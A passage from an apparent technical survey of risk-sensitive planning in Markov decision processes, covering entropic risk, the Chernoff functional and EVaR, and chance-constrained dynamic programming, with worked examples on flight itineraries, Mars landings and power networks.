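| 0.01 | 17.4 | 13.3 | Protected |
| 0.04 | −5.8 | −43.3 | Protected |
| 0.1 | −64.0 | −77.0 | Protected |
| 0.5 | −100.8 | −95.4 | Unprotected |

### Why the past drops out

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the agent has already collected $c$ and will collect a further random amount $X$, then

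$$E\bigl[e^{-\beta(c+X)}\bigr] = e^{-\beta c}\,E\bigl[e^{-\beta X}\bigr].$$

The reward already collected multiplies the score of every option by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. Let $W_t(s)$ be the smallest achievable value of $E[e^{-\beta X}]$ when $X$ is the reward still to come from state $s$ at step $t$. Then $W_H(s) = 1$, and for earlier steps

$$W_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta r(s,a,s')}\, W_{t+1}(s').$$

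Substituting $V_t = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log W_t$ gives the same recursion in units of reward:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a\; -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta\,[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,]}.$$

Optimizing exponential utility takes about as much work as the ordinary Bellman recursion, and it always yields an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the state and the time. Almost no other objective allows this.

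The product rule also makes a fixed policy easy to evaluate. Suppose we flip a fair coin for each number $r_i$ in a list, and let $G$ be the sum of the numbers whose coins land heads. Computing an exact percentile of $G$ is NP-hard, but $E[e^{-\beta G}]$ is the product of the factors $(1 + e^{-\beta r_i})/2$, which takes one multiplication per number.

Under exponential utility, the gambler choosing between fair bets of \$20 and \$100 bets \$20 after either a win or a loss in the first round, whatever the value of β. Under value at risk, the same gambler bet \$100 after a loss.

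Ignoring the past is convenient, but it is also a substantive assumption about preferences. An agent with a fixed β would pay the same premium to insure against a loss of 100 whether it owned a thousand or a million. Bernoulli's rich man and pauper would need different values of β, and someone who became rich during a run would need to change theirs. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that planners can handle other utility functions by extending the state, and that a power utility is about as easy to handle as an exponential one.

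### The link to variance

For a normal return with mean μ and variance σ², completing the square in the exponent gives $E[e^{-\beta G}] = e^{-\beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. Entropic risk is then exactly

$$U_\beta(G) = \mu - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

For other distributions this is an approximation that holds when β is small. The next term in the series is $\beta^2\kappa_3/6$, where $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment and is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail. In the running example, the preferred plan changes to the protected one at β = 0.0091 under the variance formula, but at 0.0071 under the exact objective, because the unprotected plan's third moment is much more negative.

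Unlike a variance penalty, entropic risk is monotone, because raising any outcome lowers $e^{-\beta G}$. In the earlier example, an agent that penalised variance with $k = 0.0046$ turned down a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000. An agent with exponential utility and the corresponding β of 0.0092 values the ticket at 1.09, which is far below its mean of 10 but above zero, so the agent takes it.

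### What β fails to convey

One way to choose a person's β is to ask for the largest $X$ at which they would accept a coin toss that wins $X$ or loses $X/2$. At that $X$ they are indifferent between accepting and declining, which gives $\beta \approx 0.96/X$. In the running example, anyone whose largest $X$ is between about 4 and 136 should therefore choose the protected plan. But a β chosen this way describes a taste for gambles and doesn't give a traveller the chance of arriving late. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, add that users cannot compare β with the levels of VaR and CVaR.

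Like the coefficient of a variance penalty, β also depends on the units of reward. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, give the exact rule,

$$U_\beta(cX) = c\,U_{c\beta}(X) \quad \text{for } c > 0,$$

so entropic risk fails positive homogeneity and is not coherent. If every reward in the running example were ten times as large, the protected plan would win for β between about 0.0007 and 0.023.

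The same rule complicates discounting. With a discount factor γ, the stakes at step $t$ are multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and an agent with exponential utility is close to risk-neutral when stakes are small. Hau and colleagues show that the recursion must use the coefficient $\beta\gamma^t$ at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, the coefficient falls to about a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps, so an agent may refuse a gamble at the start and accept it later in the same state. A stationary policy is therefore not optimal in general, even when the problem has no final step.

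To compute a good policy anyway, Hau and colleagues use the recursion for the first $T$ steps and the best risk-neutral policy after that. The loss is at most

$$\frac{\beta\,(\Delta r)^2}{8(1-\gamma)^2}\,\gamma^{2T},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the largest and smallest one-step rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and $T = 50$, this is about 0.0003.

Porteus proposed a simpler recursion in 1975 that keeps β fixed and so leads to a stationary policy, but it optimises a different objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the recursion's value for a stationary policy never exceeds the policy's true entropic risk. It also shows that the policy the recursion recommends need not be the best, even among stationary policies.

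For a cautious user, the most serious fault of entropic risk is that it does not bound the probability of failure. At β = 0.04, the protected plan has an entropic risk of −5.8, but this number alone does not limit how often a plan returns less than −5.8.

### From Markov's inequality to a guarantee

Moldovan and Abbeel obtained a guarantee by subtracting a suitable margin from entropic risk. The argument starts from Markov's inequality: if $Y$ is never negative and $a > 0$, then $P(Y \ge a) \le E[Y]/a$.

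1. A return of at most $z$ is the same event as $e^{-\beta G} \ge e^{-\beta z}$, for any β > 0.
2. Markov's inequality therefore gives $P(G \le z) \le e^{\beta z}\,E[e^{-\beta G}]$.
3. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for $z$ gives $z = U_\beta(G) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$.
4. This works for every β, so the planner can choose the β that gives the highest $z$.

The result is the Chernoff functional:

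$$C_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta>0}\Bigl\{\,U_\beta(G) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigr\}.$$

The user now sets a probability α, and the optimisation finds β. Increasing β reduces the margin but also lowers entropic risk. For the protected plan at α = 0.1, the best β is about 0.04. Entropic risk is then −5.8 and the margin is 57.6, so the guarantee is −63.3.

Moldovan and Abbeel write the functional for costs and prove six properties. For returns, they read as follows:

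- The return falls below $C_\alpha(G)$ with probability at most α.
- At α = 1, the functional equals the mean.
- As α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.
- For a normal return, it equals $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)}$.
- For any return, the same formula holds approximately when α is close to 1.
- It changes smoothly with α, and more caution never raises it.

The first property is guaranteed only for returns strictly below the bound. Moldovan and Abbeel state it for costs that reach or exceed the bound, but that version can fail when the bound equals the worst case. For example, at α = 0.05 the functional for the unprotected plan is −100, and the plan returns exactly −100 in 10% of runs, which is more than α.

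The normal formula comes from maximising $\mu - \beta\sigma^2/2 - \log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ over β, and the maximum is at $\beta = \sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)}/\sigma$. This also explains the fifth property. When α is near 1, the margin is small, so the best β is small and only the mean and variance matter. In the limit, the planner maximises the mean and breaks ties in favour of lower variance. Moldovan and Abbeel expect many long runs to come close to the normal case, but the protected plan does not. At α = 0.1, the normal formula gives −9 for this plan, while the true functional is −63.

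### How loose the guarantee is

| Level α | VaR, protected | CVaR, protected | Chernoff, protected | Chernoff, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | −110 | −110 | −100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | −6 | −80 | −100 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 7 | −63 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 17.4 | −16 | −41 |

At α = 0.1, the bound guarantees a return of at least −63 in 90% of runs, but the protected plan returns 20 in 99% of them. The bound is loose even for well-behaved returns, such as those that follow a normal distribution. At α = 0.01, it then lies 3.03 standard deviations below the mean, while the true percentile lies 2.33 below. The return falls short of the bound about once in 800 runs, although the user allowed once in 100.

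A loose bound can still rank plans sensibly. The Chernoff functional ranks the protected plan as better for α between about 0.019 and 0.97, a wider range than for VaR or CVaR. The looseness does more harm when someone relies on the bound's value, for example to decide when to schedule a meeting. The planner can then simulate the chosen policy and report its actual percentile.

### Searching over the scale parameter

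To find the best policy, the planner has to choose β and the policy together. Moldovan and Abbeel work with the scale parameter θ = 1/β, which has the same units as reward. Let $g(\theta)$ be the best entropic risk that any policy achieves at that θ. Dynamic programming computes it, and the planner then maximises

$$g(\theta) - \theta\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

This function can have several peaks. In the running example at α = 0.015, the protected plan gives a peak of −103.9 near θ = 17. As θ approaches 0, the function rises again to −100, the worst case of the unprotected plan. A method that started at a large θ and climbed to the nearest peak would miss this better value.

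Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this by storing values of $g$ across the whole range:

1. Compute the best worst case and the best mean, which are the limits of $g$ at θ = 0 and θ = ∞.
2. Try θ = 1, 10, 100 and so on until $g$ is within ε of the best mean, then 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on until it is within ε of the best worst case. This took 10 to 15 evaluations in their experiments.
3. For the chosen α, find the best θ so far, and evaluate $g$ at the geometric mean of that θ and its next larger neighbour.
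4. Repeat step 3 until the new value of $g$ differs from the one at the best θ by less than ε. Return the exponential-utility policy for the best θ.

Geometric spacing works because $g$ never changes faster than $R/\theta$, where $R$ is the gap between the best mean and the lowest possible return. Between limits $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, it is enough to evaluate

$$\Bigl(\frac{R}{\varepsilon} + 1\Bigr)\log\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}$$

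points, rounded up. With $R$ equal to 1,000 minutes, a precision of 10 minutes and a thousandfold range of θ, that is 698 points. The number of evaluations, and with it the computing time, grows as 1/ε. Further values of α cost almost nothing, because the stored values of $g$ serve for all of them. In practice, the whole search took about ten times as long as ordinary planning for the mean.

### Routes through a grid and across the United States

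The first experiment used the small grid with slips and traps described earlier, with runs of at most 35 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel planned for 14 values of α from 1 down to $10^{-10}$, with a precision of 1. This took 97 rounds of exponential-utility planning. The most likely paths fell into five groups. At high α the agent took short routes near the traps, and at low α it took longer, safer ones.

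The second experiment used the air-travel model. For the trip from Shreveport to Aguadilla, four itineraries emerged:

| Level α | Departure from Shreveport | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 15:45 | Dallas, Orlando |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 10:46 | Atlanta, Newark |
| 0.2 | 12:35 | Dallas, Orlando |
| 0.1 and below | 12:35 | Dallas, New Orleans, New York |

The itinerary at α = 0.2 uses the same flights from Dallas onwards as the one with the best mean, but leaves Shreveport about three hours earlier. This extends the connection in Dallas from 1 hour 40 minutes to nearly five hours, a precaution most cautious travellers would recognise. The most cautious itinerary is less obvious, because it has four flights and allows only 55 minutes in Dallas. The model accounts for the alternatives available after a missed connection, so this itinerary can still be the safest if those alternatives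 are good.

Moldovan and Abbeel then ran the planner on 500 random pairs of airports at 15 levels of α, with a precision of 10 minutes. Most pairs had a range of distinct policies, but some had only one or two. In a count of 200 pairs, 72 had only two. For 41 of those 72, one of the airports had no more than two flights a day, which left few flights to choose from. Both airports had more than ten flights a day in only nine of the 72. Airlines also tend to leave enough time between connecting flights for the original route to work on a fairly bad day, so a cautious traveller has less to improve.

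The count of distinct policies probably overstates how much they vary, because two policies counted as different if the probability of any state and action at any time differed by more than one in a million. Two travellers with the same tickets could therefore have distinct policies because they would react differently to a very rare delay.

Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that the policies agree with human intuition about risk. For the grid, they chose a problem in which the right order of routes seemed obvious, and they found that order. For the flights, they say that the right family of policies is hard to see. They checked that returns fell below the bound less often than α allowed, and that lower levels of α tended to bring a lower mean, less variance and fewer extremely bad outcomes. They did not ask travellers which itineraries they preferred. Lowering α also does not make extremely bad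 outcomes rarer in every problem. In the running example, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 switches the choice to the unprotected plan and raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 10%.

The guarantee is also only as reliable as the model's probabilities. The flight data covered a single month, and Moldovan and Abbeel kept groups of similar flights with as few as seven records. A group that small provides very little evidence about a delay that happens once in a thousand flights.

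### The same quantity as entropic value at risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced entropic value at risk (EVaR) in finance in 2011 and developed it in a longer paper in 2012, the year of Moldovan and Abbeel's work, which does not cite it. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives its formula for a cost $X$:

$$\operatorname{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_{t>0}\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{E[e^{tX}]}{\alpha}.$$

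Replacing $X$ with $-G$ and $t$ with β, and reversing the sign of the result, gives the Chernoff functional exactly.

The finance literature adds a second reading. EVaR is the lowest mean return that an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities from $p$ to $q$ within a budget:

$$C_\alpha(G) = \min_q \sum_i q_i\,g_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

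The sum in the constraint is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ departs from $p$. At α = 0.1, the opponent can raise the protected plan's chance of disaster from 1% to 64%, which gives a mean of −63. Under CVaR, the limit is 10%. Any $q$ that CVaR permits also satisfies the EVaR constraint, because if no ratio $q_i/p_i$ exceeds 1/α, the average of their logarithms cannot exceed log(1/α). EVaR is therefore never higher than CVaR, which is never higher than VaR.

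Like every worst-case mean over a fixed set of distributions, EVaR is coherent, so it rewards diversification and its ranking of options does not depend on units. For the two independent ventures from the earlier sections, splitting the stake raises EVaR at α = 0.1 from −100 to about −71. Entropic risk has a related form, which *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) describes as a soft penalty. EVaR sets a fixed limit on the divergence, whereas entropic risk lets the opponent choose any $q$ but applies a penalty of 1/β per unit of divergence.

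In a sequential problem, the opponent can use the budget at any point in the run. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the changes of probability then depend on the whole history, with constraints linking different states and times, and suggests such problems should be hard to solve. Searching over β avoids this difficulty for EVaR.

### Later planning methods

Hau and colleagues search a grid of β values chosen so that the margin $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ is 0, δ, 2δ and so on. The best entropic risk never falls as β decreases, so moving to the next smaller β on the grid lowers the objective by at most δ, the increase in the margin. The policy they find is therefore within δ of the optimum. If returns span a range $R$, the grid needs about $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/8}\cdot R/\delta$ points. With $R$ = 1,000 minutes, δ = 10 minutes and α = 0.01, that is about 76 rounds of planning,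 one per point.

The method was tested on three benchmark problems with uncertain models. At α = 0.01, it achieved an EVaR of −7,020 on the "population" problem, compared with −8,291 for a version that kept β constant despite discounting. On the other two problems the gap was small or zero.

Su and colleagues removed discounting and let runs end at random instead. If every policy eventually ends the run and the best value is finite, some stationary policy is optimal for entropic risk, and the same holds for EVaR. Value iteration and linear programming can find these policies with only minor changes.

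One of their examples shows how far random stopping can differ from discounting. Each step costs 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is certain to be −2, so its entropic risk is −2 for every β. If the run instead continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the mean is still −2, but entropic risk falls to about −6 at β = 0.5. Above about β = 0.53 it is minus infinity, because $e^{-\beta G}$ then grows faster than the probability of a long run shrinks. A planner who replaces random stopping with discounting would miss this risk.

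Su and colleagues also planned bets for a gambler who wins each one with probability 0.68. The gambler can stop at any time and must stop on reaching 7 units or going broke. At α = 0.2, the gambler never bets. At α = 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time and stops when one unit is left. At α = 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets and sometimes goes broke.

The logarithm makes learning from samples difficult because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. Thoppe and colleagues offer two solutions for Porteus's recursion. One estimates the average inside the logarithm with a separate, faster-moving variable. The other learns the exponential values directly, which makes the average outermost, so each update needs only one observed transition. Both converge to the recursion's solution. In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) extend the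 same fixed-β approach to continuous control by replacing the logarithm with a lower bound. This makes learning more stable but introduces a bias, which they show how to bound.

### A menu of cautious policies

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use exponential utility to generate candidate policies, then choose among them with a measure that people can interpret. The best policy stays the same over whole intervals of β, and when it changes, it usually does so in only one state at one time step. Their algorithm starts at β = 0 and skips any interval in which it can prove that the best policy stays the same, so it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid.

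The method was tested on a shop that can stock up to ten units and reorders over ten periods. Across the full range of caution, the planner produced just 20 policies. It computed each policy's return distribution and chose the one with the lowest probability of a poor result. The table gives the number of poor results per million runs, for two definitions of "poor".

| Method | At most 25% of the best mean | At most 50% of the best mean |
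|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 111 | 5,730 |
| Best Chernoff bound | 23 | 3,280 |
| Best of the 20 policies | 13 | 3,260 |
| Best policy that tracks the running total | 0.6 | 785 |

Choosing from the menu beat optimising the bound, and it required no extra planning for each new target. The gains were slight for CVaR at α = 0.05, where the best policy on the menu achieved 32.5, the policy with the best Chernoff bound 32.3 and the policy with the highest mean 31.5.

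The last row of the table shows how much worse a policy does when it ignores the past. A policy that tracks its total has about a twentieth as many results below the lower threshold as the best of the 20, because it can change its orders after a bad start. Marthe and colleagues found that this gap can almost disappear when rewards are rare and the agent mainly has to reach a goal. But no choice of β can close the gap in the shop, where every period adds an uncertain profit.

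## Limiting the probability of failure

Many users want a good average together with protection against one particular kind of disaster. The commuter described by Randour, for example, may want a short expected journey and also some assurance about the worst delay. A firm guarantee is often impossible, so planners limit a probability instead. They define failure in advance and solve

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(\text{failure}) \le \delta.$$

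The condition on the right is called a chance constraint, and δ is the maximum allowed probability of failure. Charnes and Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959, and researchers in water management combined it with dynamic programming in the 1970s. Under a chance constraint, an agent gives up only as much expected return as it must to keep the probability of failure at or below δ, whereas an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a target will give up any amount to make failure slightly less likely.

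*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) points out that space missions already state requirements as limits on the probability of failure. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers entered the atmosphere, ground operators compared the probability of a safe landing with a threshold to decide whether to correct the trajectory. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

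### Forbidden states and low returns

Failure can mean entering a forbidden state, as when a rover drives into a rock. The planner then needs at most one extra bit in the state to record whether the agent has already failed. Failure can also mean finishing with a return below a threshold, as when a saver retires with too little money. Capping the probability of this failure at δ amounts to setting a minimum value at risk at level δ, so the planner again needs the running total in the state. With the Chernoff functional, by contrast, the user does not choose the threshold.

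A cap on the probability of failure can apply to the whole run or to each step, and the difference can be large. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of collision at each of 50 steps. If the collisions are independent, about 40% of runs include at least one. That share rises to 50% if no run has more than one collision, and falls to 1% if the same runs collide at every step.

Spacecraft designers often cap the probability of each kind of failure separately. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of requiring a spacecraft to avoid an obstacle with a probability above 99.9%. To find the risk of the whole flight, a mission manager still has to combine these figures. Even then, *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (2024) warns that a spacecraft can briefly violate a constraint between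 the times when the planner imposes it.

### Adding up the risk of each step

The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, turns a cap on the whole run into caps on single steps. The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure at some step}) \le \sum_{t} P(\text{failure at step } t).$$

If each step $t$ fails with probability at most $\delta_t$, and the $\delta_t$ add up to at most $\delta$, then the probability of any failure during the run is at most $\delta$, no matter how the failures depend on one another. Choosing the $\delta_t$ is called risk allocation.

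The simplest allocation splits the cap equally, so a 1% cap over 50 steps becomes 0.02% per step. If failures are independent, the run can then fail with a probability of up to 0.995%, so very little of the allowance is lost. Ono, Pavone and colleagues note that this loss is of order δ² for a cap of δ, which is tiny when δ is small. But if the same runs fail at every step, the true probability is only 0.02%, a fiftieth of what the user allowed. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) finds equal splitting too cautious when constraints are perfectly correlated or when only a few of them are ever violated.

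An equal split also works badly when the danger is concentrated in one place. Suppose a robot passes through a narrow gap, with a 0.5% chance of collision, and then crosses open ground with almost none. An equal split rules out the gap, although the whole run would easily meet a 1% cap. A better allocation gives most of the allowance to the gap. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes planners that alternate between improving the route and improving the allocation. Other planners optimise both at once, which makes the problem non-convex and therefore harder. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the allocation while the system is running.

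No risk allocation removes the caution entirely. The union bound counts a run with several violations more than once because it ignores the probability that they occur together, as *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) explains.

### A toy problem with one shared allowance

*Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* (Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, 2008) gives a two-step example in which the agent's return must be positive with probability at least 0.5. The agent's first action leads to one of two states, here called A and B, where it can act boldly or carefully.

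| State and action | Return −1 | Return 1 | Return 10 | Mean | Chance of a positive return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bold | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| A, careful | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, bold | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| B, careful | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

One first action leads to B with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. The best policies all take the action that makes B more likely.

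1. An agent that is careful in both states has a mean of 0.92 and a 0.6 chance of a positive return. It can afford to give up 0.1 of that chance.
2. Boldness in A costs 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and boldness in B costs 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A deterministic agent can therefore be bold only in A, which raises its mean to 1.12.
3. Boldness is better value in B, where it adds 4 to the mean for each unit of probability given up, compared with 2.5 in A. An agent that can randomise is careful in A and bold in B with probability 5/12. This uses up the whole 0.1 and gives a mean of 1.32.

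Ordinary backward recursion cannot find this policy because it has to decide what to do in B before it has chosen the first action, and the right amount of boldness in B depends on how often the agent gets there. If the agent reached B only 40% of the time, the same allowance would let it be bold there with probability 5/6. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) likewise finds that the classic recursion on the original states does not work with a hard cap on the probability of failure over a whole mission.

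A planner can restore the recursion by applying the cap separately in each state. The agent is then bold with probability 1/4 in A and 1/3 in B, and its mean is 1.29, only 0.03 below the optimum. Without randomisation, the agent can never be bold under the separate caps, and its mean falls to 0.92.

In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) developed a related method for large problems. They derived a constraint that guarantees the overall cap when a planner applies it to each history separately. The average loss was a few percent, and the planner solved a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states in three minutes.

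Separate caps also prevent a high chance of success in one state from offsetting a low chance in another. Under the optimal policy, an agent in B has only a 0.475 chance of a positive return, which is below the required 0.5. The policy meets the overall requirement because the agent would have had a 0.6 chance in A. Defourny and colleagues question whether a decision should depend on events that can no longer happen.

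### Turning the cap into a penalty

Ono, Pavone and colleagues plan for forbidden states by limiting the expected number of steps that the agent spends in them. By the union bound, this number is at least as large as the probability of failure. It is also a sum over steps, like the return, so dynamic programming can handle it through a penalty λ for every step in a forbidden state:

1. Choose a value of λ, find the best policy by dynamic programming, and compute its expected number of forbidden steps.
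2. If the number exceeds the cap, raise λ. Otherwise lower it.
3. Stop when the range of possible values is narrow enough, and return the policy at its upper end, which meets the cap.

The search typically took 10 to 30 rounds. The guarantee is a proved one, on condition that the model's probabilities are correct.

The method can miss good policies. In the toy problem, with a penalty for a return that is not positive, the critical value of λ is 4. When λ is just below 4, the agent is bold in B and has a mean return of 1.88, but only a 0.36 chance of a positive return. When λ is just above 4, the agent is careful everywhere and its mean return is 0.92. No value of λ produces the deterministic policy with a mean return of 1.12.

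Ono, Pavone and colleagues tested how cautious the method is by simulating an agent on a map with obstacles, with 10,000 runs for each of three caps on the probability of failure. With caps of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the agent failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of runs, respectively. The last figure is a rough estimate because it is based on about six failures.

Another simulation modelled a Mars landing on real terrain, using a grid of four million positions. The lander could correct its aim at three stages, and the planner sought to minimise the expected drive to scientific targets after landing. With the probability of failure capped at 1%, the planner chose a site with a 0.99% chance of failure and an expected drive of 638 metres. With a 0.1% cap, it chose a site with a 0.016% chance of failure and an expected drive of about 645 metres.

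The looser cap saves less than eight metres of driving but makes the chance of losing the lander about sixty times as high. At the 1% cap, λ was 725, so losing the lander counted the same as 725 metres of driving. It is hard to imagine a mission team agreeing to that trade-off. Ono, Pavone and colleagues prefer caps because stakeholders usually want an explicit limit on failure instead of an arbitrary penalty. But a binding cap also implies a penalty, λ, and users can check its value to see whether the cap is too loose.

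### Choosing by lottery

A cap can make it optimal to choose between whole plans at random. In the running example, suppose the user allows negative returns in at most 5% of runs. The protected plan has a negative return in 1% of runs and the unprotected plan in 10%. The best policy picks the unprotected plan with probability 4/9, because

$$\tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.01 + \tfrac{4}{9}\times 0.10 = 0.05.$$

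Its mean is 21.9, compared with 18.7 for the protected plan alone. A variance cap led to the same kind of lottery.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, proved that a problem with $K$ caps needs a lottery over at most $K+1$ policies, so a problem with one cap needs at most two. In a path-planning problem with a 2% cap on the probability of collision, the lottery shortened the expected path from 130.8 to 104.2. But it helped in only 37 of 200 problems with randomly placed obstacles, and often only slightly.

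For the Mars landing with a 0.1% cap, the optimal lottery sends the lander to the safer site with probability 84.9% and otherwise to a site with a 0.574% chance of failure. This shortens the expected drive by about 0.7 metres and raises the overall chance of failure from 0.016% to 0.1%.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues defend the result by imagining 1,000 landers, of which 999 must land safely. The best plan then sends 849 to one site and 151 to the other. They concede that with a single lander, the lottery may break the cap for anyone who knows its outcome, although it satisfies the cap for anyone who does not. The defence is therefore little help to an operator who has seen the draw and can still change the target. A user who finds such lotteries unacceptable can allow only deterministic policies, but this gives up some expected return.

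### What happens beyond the threshold

As with the shortfall penalty, the choice of threshold can change which plan counts as safe. If failure means a return below −105, only the protected plan can fail, and a cap of 0.5% rules it out. The unprotected plan also has the higher mean, so it is the best choice at every cap. If failure means a negative return, a 0.5% cap rules out both plans, and the problem has no solution.

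The constraint, like value at risk, does not depend on the size of a loss beyond the threshold. That size affects the choice only through the mean, as it would for a risk-neutral agent. Suppose the bad return of the unprotected plan fell from −100 to −150. Its mean would drop to 21, still above that of the protected plan, so the optimal lottery under a 5% cap on the probability of a negative return would still choose the unprotected plan with probability 4/9.

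Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, raise the same objection to safety analyses based on probability alone. They propose applying CVaR to a system's greatest distance from its desired region during a run. For a storm drain, that means the average peak water level in the worst cases, which is more informative to an engineer than the chance of an overflow. The planner has to add the running maximum to the state, and the numerical example has only two dimensions.

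A cap on the probability of failure also stops constraining an agent that has already failed or can no longer avoid failing, much as value at risk at α = 0.1 placed no limit on the driver once in the traffic jam. Suppose a delivery robot may leave the marked paths in at most 5% of its runs. Once it has left them, driving over flower beds does not raise its probability of failure, so it takes any shortcut that increases its reward. Limiting the expected number of steps off the paths avoids this problem because it counts every further step, which is the same overcounting that makes the union bound cautious.

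### Capping expected cost

Limiting the expected number of steps in this way makes the problem a constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward and the expected total cost $E[C]$ must stay below a limit. Constrained MDPs are much easier to solve than problems with chance constraints. The expected reward and cost are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a planner with a known model can use linear programming.

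Whether such a limit also bounds the probability of failure depends on the cost:

- If the agent pays 1 at its first failure and nothing otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of failure.
- If it pays 1 for every step in a forbidden state, the expected cost is at least the probability of failure. Keeping it below δ is sufficient but can be stricter than necessary.
- If costs are never negative and failure means a total above $d$, Markov's inequality gives $P(C > d) \le E[C]/d$. Keeping the expected cost below $\delta d$ is then sufficient, but often much too strict.
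- If costs can be negative, savings in good runs can offset disasters in bad ones, and a limit on the expected cost alone guarantees nothing.

Suppose one policy always costs 1, while another costs 100 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected cost of 1. If failure means a cost above 50, the first policy never fails and the second fails in 1% of runs. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.5% using Markov's inequality, the planner would have to limit the expected cost to 0.25, which rules out even the first policy.

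This stricter limit can make little difference to the return. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) tested both kinds of limit on a model of a 14-node power network with a battery. Failure meant too much accumulated overload on the lines, and its probability was capped at 15%. The best deterministic policy under the chance constraint had a return of 4.464, compared with 4.455 for the best policy under the corresponding limit on expected cost, a difference of 0.2%.

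Discounting can weaken the guarantee more, because it makes late failures count for less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this effect when every unsafe step incurs a cost. In a run of 500 steps with an intended cap of 1% on the probability of failure, a discount factor of 0.999 weakens the guarantee to 1.3%. A factor of 0.99 weakens it to 30%, since a failure at the last step then counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. Tightening the limit on expected cost restores the intended cap.

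### Guarantees for agents that learn

A learning agent must estimate its chance of failure from samples. Lu and Yi give a statistical guarantee that holds with a confidence the user chooses, such as 95%. Their learner samples every action in every state and works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the data. For each candidate policy, it then calculates the chance of failure backwards from the end, assuming the worst of these probabilities at each step. The state includes how much more cost the agent is allowed to incur.

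The same samples can be used for all candidate policies. The number needed grows as $1/\rho^2$, where ρ is a safety margin below the cap, and Lu and Yi proved that no method can do substantially better. In the power network, 5,000 samples per state and action were enough to find the best policy in all 60 trials. But the result applies to finite models in which each action has few possible next states, and it assumes that the planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be very hard.

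Their second method learns directly from runs, without estimating the transition probabilities, then tests the finished policy on new runs. For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the test needs about 74,000 runs. If the failure probability is capped at 5%, the policy passes only if at most 4.5% of these runs fail. Otherwise, the method returns no policy.

Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker check to plan spacecraft trajectories. A conventional optimiser first computes a route, and a learned controller then corrects deviations from it. The method simulates many flights and requires the share that violates a constraint to stay within the cap. It works for any disturbance a computer can simulate, and they applied it to a transfer from Earth to Mars and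 to a rocket landing. They describe the guarantees as "empirical rather than analytic". Without a margin, sampling error can let a policy pass even though it exceeds the cap. For example, a policy with a true failure rate of 6% would pass a 5% test on 1,000 runs about one time in ten.

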